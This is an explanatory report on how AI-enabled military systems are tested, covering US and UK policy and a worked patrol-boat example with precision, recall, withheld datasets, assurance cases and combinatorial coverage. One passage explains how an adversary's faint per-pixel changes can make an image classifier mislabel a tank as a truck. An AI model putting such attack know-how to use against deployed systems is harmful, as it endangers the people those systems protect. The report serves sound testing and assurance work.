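# How AI-enabled military systems are tested, and the limits, costs and hazards of testing them

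## What is military test and evaluation, and what does AI change?

Military test and evaluation is the work of finding out how a weapon, vehicle or piece of software behaves, ideally before troops depend on it. Testers put the system in stated conditions and record what it does. Evaluators judge those records against stated criteria, such as a detection range or a maximum rate of false alarms. The same people often do both jobs, but either can go wrong on its own. Even a well-run trial is of little use if nobody decided beforehand what would count as a pass. The same is true of a precise criterion if all the data come from a desert range and the war is in the Baltic.

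Fielding a system, which means giving it to forces for real use, is decided separately from the evaluation, so a good evaluation doesn't guarantee it. The officials who decide weigh the test results against cost, urgency and the danger of going without the system. They may knowingly field a system with faults. For example, a drone that fails to spot one enemy vehicle in five may still be a great improvement on a soldier with binoculars.

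### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specification. Operational testing comes later and has typical military users operate the system in realistic conditions, to see whether it does its job. A sonar can meet its full specification in a calm basin with the company's engineers at the controls, and still be useless to a tired crew in a heavy sea.

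American operational testers follow the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that covers nearly everything the department buys. They must test a version of the system representative of what troops will receive, with trained operators, in scenarios based on how the forces plan to fight. They judge whether it accomplishes the mission, whether units can keep it running, whether it survives attack and, for a weapon, whether it destroys what it hits. The instruction calls for testing across the "full spectrum of natural and man-made environments", including extremes, and against the full range of relevant threats expected over the program's life. Planners must also use risk to arrive at a "defensible scope". These demands conflict because nobody can test the full spectrum, so planners have to choose what to test and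 justify the choice.

In practice the two phases overlap. Operational testers may count data from a company's own trials or from developmental tests if they first score the data and check that later hardware or software changes have not made it outdated. Much of the data comes from simulation, in which a computer model replaces the machine, its surroundings or both. A live test uses the real machine in the real world.

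### Who does the testing in the United States

| Body | Part in testing |
|---|---|
| Developer, usually a company | Builds the system and runs the first tests on it |
| Program office | Manages the program and its contracts; arranges and pays for testing |
| Service test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command | Plan and run operational tests for their own service |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees developmental testing; approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programs under oversight |
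| Operational testing office (Director of Operational Test and Evaluation) | Chooses which systems to oversee, monitors their operational tests and reports on them independently |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Issues guidance and methods for testing AI |

Several bodies are involved in testing so that some of them are independent of the people who need the system to pass. A developer wants the sale, and a program office wants to keep its schedule. A service test agency is outside the program office but still belongs to the service that asked for the system. The operational testing office is outside the services and advises the Secretary of Defense directly. But it monitors only the systems on its oversight list, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous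 Weapons Rules* (2026).

Authority over drone and robotic boat programs has recently become more concentrated. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a memo of July 2026, gives one manager authority over the development, purchase and fielding of most uncrewed systems, apart from existing major programs. A single manager can move faster than a dozen offices, but also bears more of the pressure to field systems, so it is more important that someone else judges the tests.

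### Three example systems

An AI-enabled system is a military system that uses software that learned from data, or that makes complex decisions, for some of its functions. These systems vary widely, and three examples will recur in this report.

The simplest AI-enabled military system is an image classifier that finds vehicles. It labels what a drone or satellite picture contains, such as a tank, a truck, a bus or no vehicle. The classifier doesn't move or fire anything itself, but a weapon may use its output. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Software on each drone could identify and rank targets from camera images and adjust the flight path after the radio link failed. This account comes from Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need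 an Overhaul*.

An uncrewed aircraft or boat may carry such a classifier along with software for steering, avoiding collisions and pursuing a mission. A vehicle that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control is an autonomous system. A system can have either autonomy or machine learning without the other. A boat can patrol by itself using rules that engineers wrote by hand, and an aircraft that a person steers from takeoff to landing can carry a learned classifier.

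The last example is a software agent that proposes plans to a commander. Just Security describes a version that the company Scale AI promotes as "agentic warfare", in which AI agents combine incoming data and offer the commander possible courses of action. Such agents usually run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The agent does not control any physical equipment, and a person decides whether to act on its plan.

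### What AI changes

With conventional software, testers can read the rules. If the code tells a boat to turn right when another vessel comes within 200 meters, a tester can try 199 meters and 201, and has good reason to expect other distances on each side of the limit to produce the same behavior. Nobody wrote the rules inside a learned classifier. Engineers showed it many labeled pictures, and an algorithm adjusted millions of internal numbers until the classifier labeled most of them correctly. No line of code corresponds to "tank under camouflage net, low sun", so a tester can't check that case by reading the code. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in scenarios that nobody has tested. The guidebook also covers complex rule-based systems, since hand-written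 software can grow too complicated to test fully, but an engineer can at least trace a failure in such software to its cause.

An AI system may produce different results when a test is repeated. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a planning agent built on one can produce two different plans when given the same reports twice. If one plan in twenty is unsound, a tester who runs the scenario once will miss the fault 95 percent of the time. An image classifier usually gives the same answer for identical pictures, but a camera on a moving boat never takes exactly the same picture twice, so the classifier's answers can also vary in the field.

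Small differences in the input can matter a great deal, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that a classifier scores an image for "tank" by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, *xᵢ*, by a learned weight, *wᵢ*, and adding up the results. Now let an opponent change every pixel by a tiny amount *ε*, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|).

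With a million pixels, changes too faint for anyone to see can add up to a large drop in the score for "tank", and the classifier labels the tank a truck. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes to an image they often behave enough like one for the attack to work. Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. A classifier can therefore pass a test with noisy pictures and still fail against an enemy who has worked out which way to change each pixel.

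Autonomy also removes the trained operator, who compensates for many faults in ordinary equipment. A pilot who notices that an instrument has frozen can fly by the others. Testers of a crewed aircraft can largely take the pilot's judgment as given, because the service trained and examined the pilot separately. In an autonomous aircraft that judgment is part of the machine, so the testers have to examine it along with the engine. The Department of Defense guidebook describes this as a shift of safety responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It also states that requirements for autonomous behavior are often vague, inconsistent or impossible to test. "Navigate safely in traffic," for example, is a reasonable goal for a boat but is too vague to serve as a test criterion.

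A commander reads the planning agent's proposals, but how much this protects against the problem depends on whether the commander has the time and information to spot a bad plan. Testers need to include commanders in the trial, working at a realistic pace, because testing the agent alone cannot show whether they would catch its bad plans.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on testing autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets,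 or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Under those rules, every such weapon must go through verification (checking that it was built to specification) and validation (checking that it meets the needs of the job), followed by realistic developmental and operational testing, including against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which arises when the parts interact. Where the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that its algorithms can take in new data and change quickly. After the first operational test, testers must still check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. These requirements apply whichever purchasing route the program takes, and whether or not the operational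 testing office oversees it.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. In the first review, the officials verify that adequate test plans exist. In the second, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the reviews, including purely semi-autonomous ones and supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a ship or base. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

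The Department of Defense directive sets no numerical pass mark. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and the chance of striking something unintended must fall to "acceptable levels". The drafters paired that phrase with a reminder that a weapon that never fires is not the goal. One argument for omitting a number is that a failure rate tolerable for a missile interceptor at sea would be intolerable for a drone over a town, and the standard is supposed to rise with the consequences of a mistake. But the omission leaves outsiders little to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review.

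The directive covers an armed autonomous boat but expressly excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. That rules out the unarmed version of the same boat and, on a plain reading, the planning agent. The classifier is covered only as part of a weapon. These systems are still subject to the Pentagon's ordinary test rules, and a separate document, Manual 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly. But the line between weapon systems and other systems looks increasingly awkward. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for testing, because an error in choosing the target does the same harm however the software is classified.

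A second gap is that the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so an armed prototype can operate on a range before the final review.

### Was the directive revised in 2026?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, September 3, and called for a review every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending on July 24. The rules above date from January 2023, and any later reissue may have changed them.

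The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for rigorous testing and orders standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. Which instruction takes priority will depend on which barriers officials consider unnecessary. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or sped up fielding.

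In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, specify criteria for testing and set up a repository of failures and near misses. A law would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave more of the detail to the department. The Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether the Senate language would make it into the final law.

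### The United Kingdom

Britain's defence ministry sets its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, its policy on dependable AI. Version 1.1 dates from November 13, 2024, and its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A companion policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" that comes from human involvement suited to the context. It also lists reliability among its ethical principles, under which the ministry must be able to demonstrate that its AI-enabled systems are reliable, robust and secure, which means testing them. Testers face much the same difficulty with "appropriate human oversight" as with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Someone has to turn the phrase into something measurable, such as how many seconds an operator needs to notice that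 a boat has gone wrong and stop it.

### Coverage, cost and hazard

Testers face the same obstacles whichever country's rules apply. A system's situation space is every combination of place, weather, target, enemy action, equipment state and human action that it could meet. Coverage is the share of that space, or of a chosen set of combinations within it, that the tests have exercised. A patrol boat's situation space is far too large to cover, and because the boat's software learned its behavior, a good result in one part of the space is weak evidence about neighboring parts.

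More tests would help, but they cost money, take up range time and add months of delay, and forces face risks while they wait for a system. Live tests also put moving machines near people. Test safety means protecting people, property and outsiders from the test itself, which is harder when the purpose of the test is to find out what the machine will do. These problems lead to the argument that testing can create hazards, and that requiring more of it may not always improve safety.

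## What steps take a system from a dataset to a field trial?

Suppose a navy is buying an uncrewed patrol boat to watch the approaches to a harbor. The boat steers itself, and a machine-learning detector searches its camera images for small armed boats among the ferries and fishing boats. When the detector finds one, the patrol boat follows it and alerts an operator ashore. The tests described here follow the sequence in the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems.

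Testers first examine the detector and its camera alone, then all the software that works out what is around the boat, then the complete boat, and finally the boat working alongside other vessels. They start with the parts because they can't test the whole system comprehensively. The guidebook describes the number of possible interactions between autonomous software and the world as "unmanageably large".

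The department wants testers present before there is anything to test, when officials write the requirements. These have to state what decisions the boat must make, what it needs to know to make them, and how evaluators will tell a good decision from a bad one. One requirement might be that the boat flag eight in ten armed boats within two kilometers in daylight, with no more than one false alarm an hour.

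| Step | What is real | Rough number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the detector on data | Most of the pictures | Thousands to millions of pictures |
| Automated simulation | The boat's software | Millions to trillions of scenarios |
| Running on the boat's own processor | Software and computer | About 70 scenarios a day per test bench |
| Simulation with human operators | Software, computer and people | About 15 scenarios a day per crew |
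| Live boat, simulated threats | Boat and sea | Up to 8 runs a day |
| Live trials on a closed range | Boat, sea and target boats | About 4 runs a day |
| Operational trial in an exercise | Nearly everything except the enemy | A few dozen encounters |

The figure of trillions comes from the guidebook. The other counts are rough estimates for this boat. They assume that an encounter lasts 20 minutes, that operators work a six-hour day with breaks, and that a run at sea takes one hour with simulated threats and two hours with real target boats, because the real boats have to get back into position.

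### Scoring the detector on pictures

The first test uses pictures instead of a real boat. People label the pictures by hand, and testers compare the detector's answers with the labels. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pictures show an armed boat. The detector raises an alarm on 120 pictures, 80 of which do show one.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Armed boat in the picture | 80 hits | 20 misses |
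| No armed boat | 40 false alarms | 860 correct rejections |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 80 ÷ 120 = 67 percent

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 80 ÷ 100 = 80 percent

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 94 percent here. This is less impressive than it sounds next to the other two figures, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90 percent on the same pictures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the more extreme example of a model for predicting terrorism that always answers "no attack", which is useless even though it is right 99.99999 percent of the time.

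Developers can usually trade precision against recall. The detector gives each picture a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose they raise the threshold, and hits fall to 60 and false alarms to 10. Precision rises to 86 percent and recall drops to 60 percent. Accuracy rises to 95 percent, although the detector now misses twice as many armed boats.

Which setting is better depends on what an alarm leads to. Forty false alarms matter little if an operator only has to glance at a screen, but they matter a lot if each one sends out a helicopter. A common single score called F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, doesn't account for this difference because it gives both equal weight. The two settings have similar F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.71. The Department of Defense warns that for most real missions commanders would prefer one model over another even if their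 F1 scores were equal, and it makes testers responsible for checking that the chosen measure reflects what the forces need.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are, so a precision figure means little unless the tester reports that too. One picture in ten in this test set shows an armed boat, but on a real patrol it might be one in a thousand. Of 100,000 pictures from such a patrol, 100 would show armed boats. At the original threshold, the detector would find 80 of them and raise about 4,440 false alarms, if it erred on harmless pictures as often as before. The same detector's precision would then be under 2 percent.

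The score doesn't measure performance over time. A camera takes many pictures of the same vessel, so a miss in one may not matter. But glare that hides the vessel in one picture will probably hide it in the next four as well, so a detector with 80 percent recall is likely to miss five pictures in a row more often than the roughly once in 3,000 tries expected if misses were independent. The score also doesn't show what the boat does after an alarm, since a stored picture doesn't change when the boat turns.

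### Four datasets, one of them withheld

A detector can also score well because it was trained on the test pictures or on very similar ones. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. To prevent such inflated scores, it divides the data into four sets.

Developers use the training dataset to teach the detector. They use the validation dataset, which comes from the same population of pictures, to check the detector's progress and adjust settings such as the number of layers in the network. Once learning is complete, developers and testers measure the detector on a shared test dataset so that both evaluate it in the same way. The independent test dataset shares no pictures with the other three, and the testers keep it from the developers.

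The reason for withholding it has little to do with cheating. Imagine that the developers make twenty versions of the detector, all with a true recall of 80 percent, and score each one on 100 pictures of armed boats. Chance alone will spread the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 4 percentage points.

If the versions make mistakes on different pictures, the best of the twenty will score around 87 percent. The developers will keep that version and report that score, but it will score only about 80 percent on new pictures. The gap is larger if developers study the pictures the detector missed and add similar ones to the training data, because the test dataset then measures how well they fixed those particular misses.

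The independent dataset also differs in content. The shared test pictures may come from the same population as the training pictures, for example the same harbor in the same summer. The manual requires the independent set to include both familiar and new kinds of examples, to represent real operations, and to allow for erroneous inputs. For the boat, that could mean winter light, another coast and salt on the lens. The detector may therefore score lower on this set because the developers tuned it to the shared test set or because the new pictures are harder. Testers can tell these causes apart by scoring the familiar and new pictures separately.

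According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, a common practice is to hold back 10 to 30 percent of the available data for testing and to give part of that to outside testers. A random sample of the developer's own pictures is better than nothing, but it has the same gaps as the rest. It may also contain near-copies of the training pictures, such as video frames taken a second apart, so it is safer to divide the data by voyage than by frame.

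The data need testing too. In a known fault called "giraffing", a model reports giraffes in images that contain none, because giraffes were too common in its training data. A detector trained mostly on images from naval exercises, nearly all of which show an attacker, could likewise report attackers that aren't there. If the training data include computer-generated images, the detector may also learn a pattern that exists only in those images, and developers seldom know beforehand which patterns it will rely on. The guidebook advises comparing the statistics of the real and generated data, and watching during training for a gap between the scores on each.

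### Automated simulation

Next, the team has the boat's software control a simulated boat. A computer also simulates the waves, the other vessels and the operator. Because no people are involved, the simulation can run faster than real time and on many machines at once.

In a simulator, unlike in tests on stored pictures, the boat's actions affect what happens next. Testers can see whether it follows the right vessel, keeps clear of a ferry and turns for home before the fuel runs out. They can also stage encounters that would be too dangerous at sea. The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals, and advises running the same software that the real boat will carry.

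The department could run the "trillions of scenarios" it talks about only if they were very short or very simple. A trillion encounters of 20 minutes each add up to about 38 million years, which would take a thousand computers about 38 years to simulate even if each ran a thousand times faster than real time. To save time, a simulation may skip the camera images, give the software a list of nearby vessels, and delete a fifth of them at random to imitate a detector with 80 percent recall. But real misses cluster in glare and spray, which this simulation doesn't include.

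Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so speeding up the simulation makes it less realistic. Simulators built on different game engines, such as Unity and Unreal Engine, are harder to connect because they handle rotation differently.

Two other methods cover many cases without playing out encounters. Automated tools can analyze the source code to find inputs that lead to unacceptable outputs. Formal analysis proves mathematically that a model of the software always stays within some limit, such as a minimum distance from other vessels. The proof covers every case in the model, but it applies to the real boat only as far as the model matches the boat.

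### Running on the real processor

So far the software may have run on a large server. Testers now move it to the computer that the boat will carry and connect that computer to a simulated world running at normal speed. Engineers call this processor-in-the-loop testing, and they do it mainly to find out whether decisions arrive in time. Two boats heading straight for each other, each traveling at 30 knots, approach at about 31 meters a second. If the boat's computer takes two seconds longer than the server did, the boats are more than 60 meters closer when it reacts.

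Moving the software can also change the detector, because developers often compress a learned model to fit a smaller computer. The Department of Defense manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression or conversion. The precision and recall from the first step describe the uncompressed detector, so testers have to score the compressed one on the boat's own hardware to get figures that apply to the boat.

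Bench testing still leaves out physical conditions such as vibration, overheating and moisture, and the simulator supplies every sensor reading. Tests are also slower, because a 20-minute encounter now takes 20 minutes to run.

### Simulation with human operators

Testers then connect the same bench to consoles and have operators use them, to see whether the operators trust the boat about as much as it deserves. Operators who trust it too little will override its good decisions, and those who trust it too much will miss its bad ones. Under the manual, testers also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

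On the patrol where armed boats are rare, an operator would see about 55 false alarms for every real one, and will dismiss some of the real alarms along with the false ones. A recall of 80 percent is therefore an upper limit on what the boat and operator achieve together. At this step, testers can measure how many real alarms the operator dismisses and whether the number grows toward the end of a shift.

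The weakness of these sessions is that they differ from a real watch in two ways that affect how alert operators are. The operators know they are in a session and that nobody will drown if they are slow. They also face threats far more often, because a session with a realistic number of attackers would usually have none. The two effects may not cancel out.

### A live boat facing simulated threats

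The boat now goes to sea, but its attackers are simulated. This is called live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing. The live part is the real boat. Virtual elements are simulated vessels that real people operate from consoles, and constructive elements are simulated vessels with simulated crews. The boat can face twenty attackers at once, at night, without anyone having to assemble twenty crews and put them in its path.

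Testers learn how the engine and steering cope when the software commands hard maneuvers in real waves, but they may learn much less about the detector. If the simulator sends the attackers' positions straight to the boat's tracking software, the camera and detector play no part in the encounter. If it draws the attackers into the camera images instead, the result depends on how realistic the drawings are. Readers who are told only that "the boat defeated twenty attackers in LVC testing" can't tell which method the testers used.

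Developers can also test the software on a substitute platform. For aircraft, the Department of Defense describes a possible progression from simulated physics models to cheap small drones, then to a complex stand-in for a fighter, such as the X-62A VISTA, and finally to the intended aircraft. A navy could test the patrol boat's software on an old motor launch, with a sailor aboard who can take the wheel.

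### Live trials on a closed range

The boat then meets real target boats on a closed stretch of water, where the test team plans and controls what it encounters. Its camera picks up light reflecting off real waves, the detector searches the images, and the boat turns or fails to turn. This is the first good chance to see any fault between image and maneuver that the earlier steps missed.

The control that makes a field trial useful also makes it artificial. The target crews follow a plan and aren't trying to win, and there are no fishermen using nets in unexpected ways. The trial covers only the weather at the range that week, so one held in calm June water provides no data on February conditions. The sample is also small, since ten days at four runs a day yield 40 encounters.

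### An operational trial in an exercise

In the operational trial, ordinary sailors use the boat in a war game or training exercise, alongside other units and against people playing the enemy. Testers now measure whether the sailors protect the harbor better with the boat than without it, instead of measuring the detector's recall. Faults in training, manuals, spare parts and radio procedure count, because any of them can ruin the result.

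An exercise is more realistic than any earlier step, but its failures are hard to explain. If an intruder gets through, the detector may have missed it, the operator may have been busy with another alarm, or the radio link may have dropped. So much varies at once that a few dozen encounters are rarely enough to identify the cause, and testers cannot rerun the exercise with only one thing changed. They usually go back several steps and replay the incident on the bench, using data recorded from the boat.

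### Using cheap tests to choose costly ones

The Department of Defense describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy among these methods. Methods can cover many varied cases only by making simplifying assumptions. The most accurate methods, such as operational tests, are "expensive, time-consuming, and incapable of examining large numbers of circumstances". No single method gives enough evidence, so the department recommends alternating repeatedly between the two kinds.

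In one cycle for the boat, testers might run a million simple simulations, varying distance, sun angle and wave height. Suppose they find that the boat nearly always detects an armed boat within one kilometer and nearly always fails beyond four, but that results vary widely between two and three kilometers when the sun is low. They would learn almost nothing from another live run at half a kilometer, where the outcome is predictable, so they would use most of their 40 live runs in the conditions where results vary.

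Then the team compares the live and simulated results. Suppose the simulation predicted 30 detections in those 40 runs and the boat made 18. A gap that large usually means an assumption in the simulation is wrong. For example, the simulated sea may not glitter. The engineers correct the model and repeat the large batch of simulations, because the mistake affected all of those results, not just the ones the team checked at sea. Once the live and simulated results agree, the team adds another part of the system or a wider range of conditions and repeats the cycle.

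The department argues, plausibly, that this keeps costs down by avoiding redundant tests of the full system. But testers can use the simulation to find difficult conditions only among those it represents. If it leaves out glitter, low sun will look no harder than high sun, and testers will do no live runs in low sun. It seems prudent to spend some of the live runs on conditions that look easy in the simulation, to check the simulation itself. The next section, on coverage, describes the methods for choosing cases in detail.

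### Combining the results in an assurance case

By now the navy has precision and recall figures, a million simulated encounters, timing data, operator records, 40 live runs and an exercise report. Testers combine these in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. They do this because no single result shows that the boat is fit for use, and the results can't simply be averaged.

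Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a standard way to do this. They work at the Pentagon's AI office, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve what it is for without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. That is far too broad to test, so the team breaks it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support or refute it. The team also lists what the Department of Defense guidebook calls "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Part of the boat's case could look like this:

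| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags 80 percent of armed boats within 2 km in daylight | Score on the independent test dataset; range trials | All the pictures come from one season |
| The boat stays at least 100 meters from other vessels | Automated simulation; processor timing; range trials | Simulated ferries never turn without warning |
| An operator can stop the boat within 10 seconds | Operator simulation; exercise | Operators were expecting trouble |

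The work has three phases. The team first writes down the claims, the kinds of evidence it will need, and who will review and accept the case. Doing this before testing makes it harder to adjust a claim to fit a disappointing result. The team then tests, analyzes the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, repeating this until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, the case holds only while the boat operates within the scope the case covers and its risks stay acceptable, so the team monitors both conditions and reassesses the case at intervals and after major changes.

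Kapusta and colleagues see one advantage in bringing separate specialists into the same argument. In their example, a cybersecurity team checks a robot for ordinary software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its machinery is reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has considered that an altered image could make it move dangerously, because the problem lies between their fields. Somebody would have to check for this kind of problem to support a claim such as "the boat stays 100 meters away, even when an enemy interferes with its camera."

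The framework doesn't set a required level of performance or acceptable risk, leaving system developers to establish the criteria with guidance from their own organizations. Like the "sufficient confidence" standard in Directive 3000.09, this allows for very different systems but also lets a lenient organization set low requirements. The document also acknowledges that programs need more detail before they can put the framework into practice.

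Reviewers also have no agreed way to calculate how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose they are 95 percent sure of each of the three claims in the table. Their confidence that all three are true could be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, depending on whether the claims would tend to fail together. With twenty claims, the range is zero to 95 percent. In practice, experienced people judge the argument by reading it, and the assurance case makes their reasoning visible so that others can challenge the weakest step. Reviewers may accept weaker evidence about the learned software if the boat also carries a proven runtime monitor, a simple component that blocks unsafe actions.

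### AI that the manual does not cover

The patrol boat's detector is the kind of AI that American test procedures handle best. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known correct answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for those types mature.

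The exclusions make technical sense. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. Its data come from its own behavior, so testers have no fixed set of labeled pictures to divide into four. Generative AI, which includes the language models behind planning agents, is hard to score because its tasks may have no single correct answer. Two quite different plans for defending a harbor may both be good, so testers can't count hits and misses. Oddly, the manual still lists hallucinations, the false or nonsensical content that generative AI is known for producing, among the things test plans must account for.

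No later version of the manual had appeared by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries as recent as July 10, 2026, still gives the manual's original date and shows no changes to it. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems is dated February 27, 2025, in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future releases. The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems omits decision aids that take no physical action.

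A planning agent built on a language model therefore falls outside the manual and the autonomy guidebook, and the guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves the main questions about it for later. The Pentagon's general rules for operational testing still apply to the agent. If the patrol boat's steering software was trained by reinforcement learning, the manual's procedures would cover the boat's detector but not the software that acts on the detector's alarms.

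The forces are adopting these kinds of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, records 378 AI use cases across the department as of February. Those the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. In August, the department added two more commercial language models to the one already on its internal portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A chatbot for staff is very different from an agent that plans a harbor's defense, and may need little military testing. To test the agent, testers can borrow several of the steps used for the boat, especially the simulation with people at the consoles, but they will have to work out for themselves what counts as a miss.

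## How many situations could a system meet, and which ones get tested?

The navy in the last section could afford about 40 live runs of its patrol boat. To choose them well, testers need a list of factors that might affect how the boat performs. Suppose they list ten factors and divide each into four levels.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Place | Open water, harbor mouth, river, anchorage |
| Light | High sun, low sun, dusk, night |
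| Weather | Clear, rain, haze, fog |
| Sea | Calm, slight, moderate, rough |
| Target type | Skiff, speedboat, jet ski, converted fishing boat |
| Target's action | Direct approach, weaving, drifting, hiding behind a ferry |
| Number of attackers | 1, 2, 3 to 5, more than 5 |
| Other traffic | None, ferries, fishing boats, a mixture |
| Boat's equipment | All working, salt on the lens, radar failed, radio link lost |
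| Operator ashore | Watching, busy, tired, steering by remote control |

Each trial uses one level of every factor, so the number of different trials is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

Testing each situation once would take about 287 years at ten live trials a day, with no days off. At four a day, the boat's rate in trials with real targets, it would take about 718 years.

The coverage section of the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists ten factors for weather alone, including humidity, currents and sun angle. It then adds terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces, and puts the total at "billions to trillions of combinations". Fifteen factors with four levels each are enough to give about a billion combinations, and twenty give about a trillion. The order of events produces equally large numbers. An attacker who picks one of four maneuvers every minute has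 about 1.1 trillion ways to conduct a 20-minute approach.

Testers have long faced more combinations of conditions than they can test, and engineers usually estimate the untested results from the tested ones. If they have measured a gun's range at several barrel angles, they can calculate the range at the angles in between, because the physics is well understood. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental testing office, explains that this is difficult with machine learning because small changes in the input often produce "chaotic changes" in the output, and no underlying theory justifies estimating results between test points.

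The guidebook separates the realism of each trial from the number and spread of trials. Repeating one trial many times shows how much the results vary under those conditions, but nothing about other conditions. The guidebook also warns against confusing test coverage with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This matters particularly for a learned detector, which typically runs the same code on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty sea could run nearly all of it.

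The department lists fifteen methods that can help with coverage. It doesn't say how much coverage is enough.

### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing is a way of covering all the small combinations without running all the large ones. It is easiest to see with three factors that have two levels each. There are eight possible trials, but these four include every pair of settings:

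| Trial | Light | Sea | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Skiff |
| 2 | Day | Rough | Jet ski |
| 3 | Night | Calm | Jet ski |
| 4 | Night | Rough | Skiff |

Night and day each appear with both sea conditions and both targets, and each sea condition appears with each target. If the boat always fails when it meets a jet ski at night, trial 3 will reveal the failure, but if it fails only when the sea is also rough, none of the four trials will.

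The full list of ten factors contains 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720 combinations. One trial covers 45 of them, so testers need at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 trials to cover them all. For triples, there are 7,680 combinations and each trial covers 120, so testers need at least 64 trials.

Those minimums assume that no trial ever repeats a combination that an earlier one covered. With four levels per factor, mathematicians can arrange this for all pairs only when there are five factors or fewer. Beyond that some repetition is unavoidable. Lists of trials that do cover everything are called covering arrays, and the published ones for ten four-level factors are somewhat larger than the simple minimums:

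| What the trials cover | Combinations to cover | Simple minimum | Trials in a published array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 720 | 16 | 24 |
| Every triple | 7,680 | 64 | 112 |
| Every set of four | 53,760 | 256 | 508 |
| All ten factors together | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

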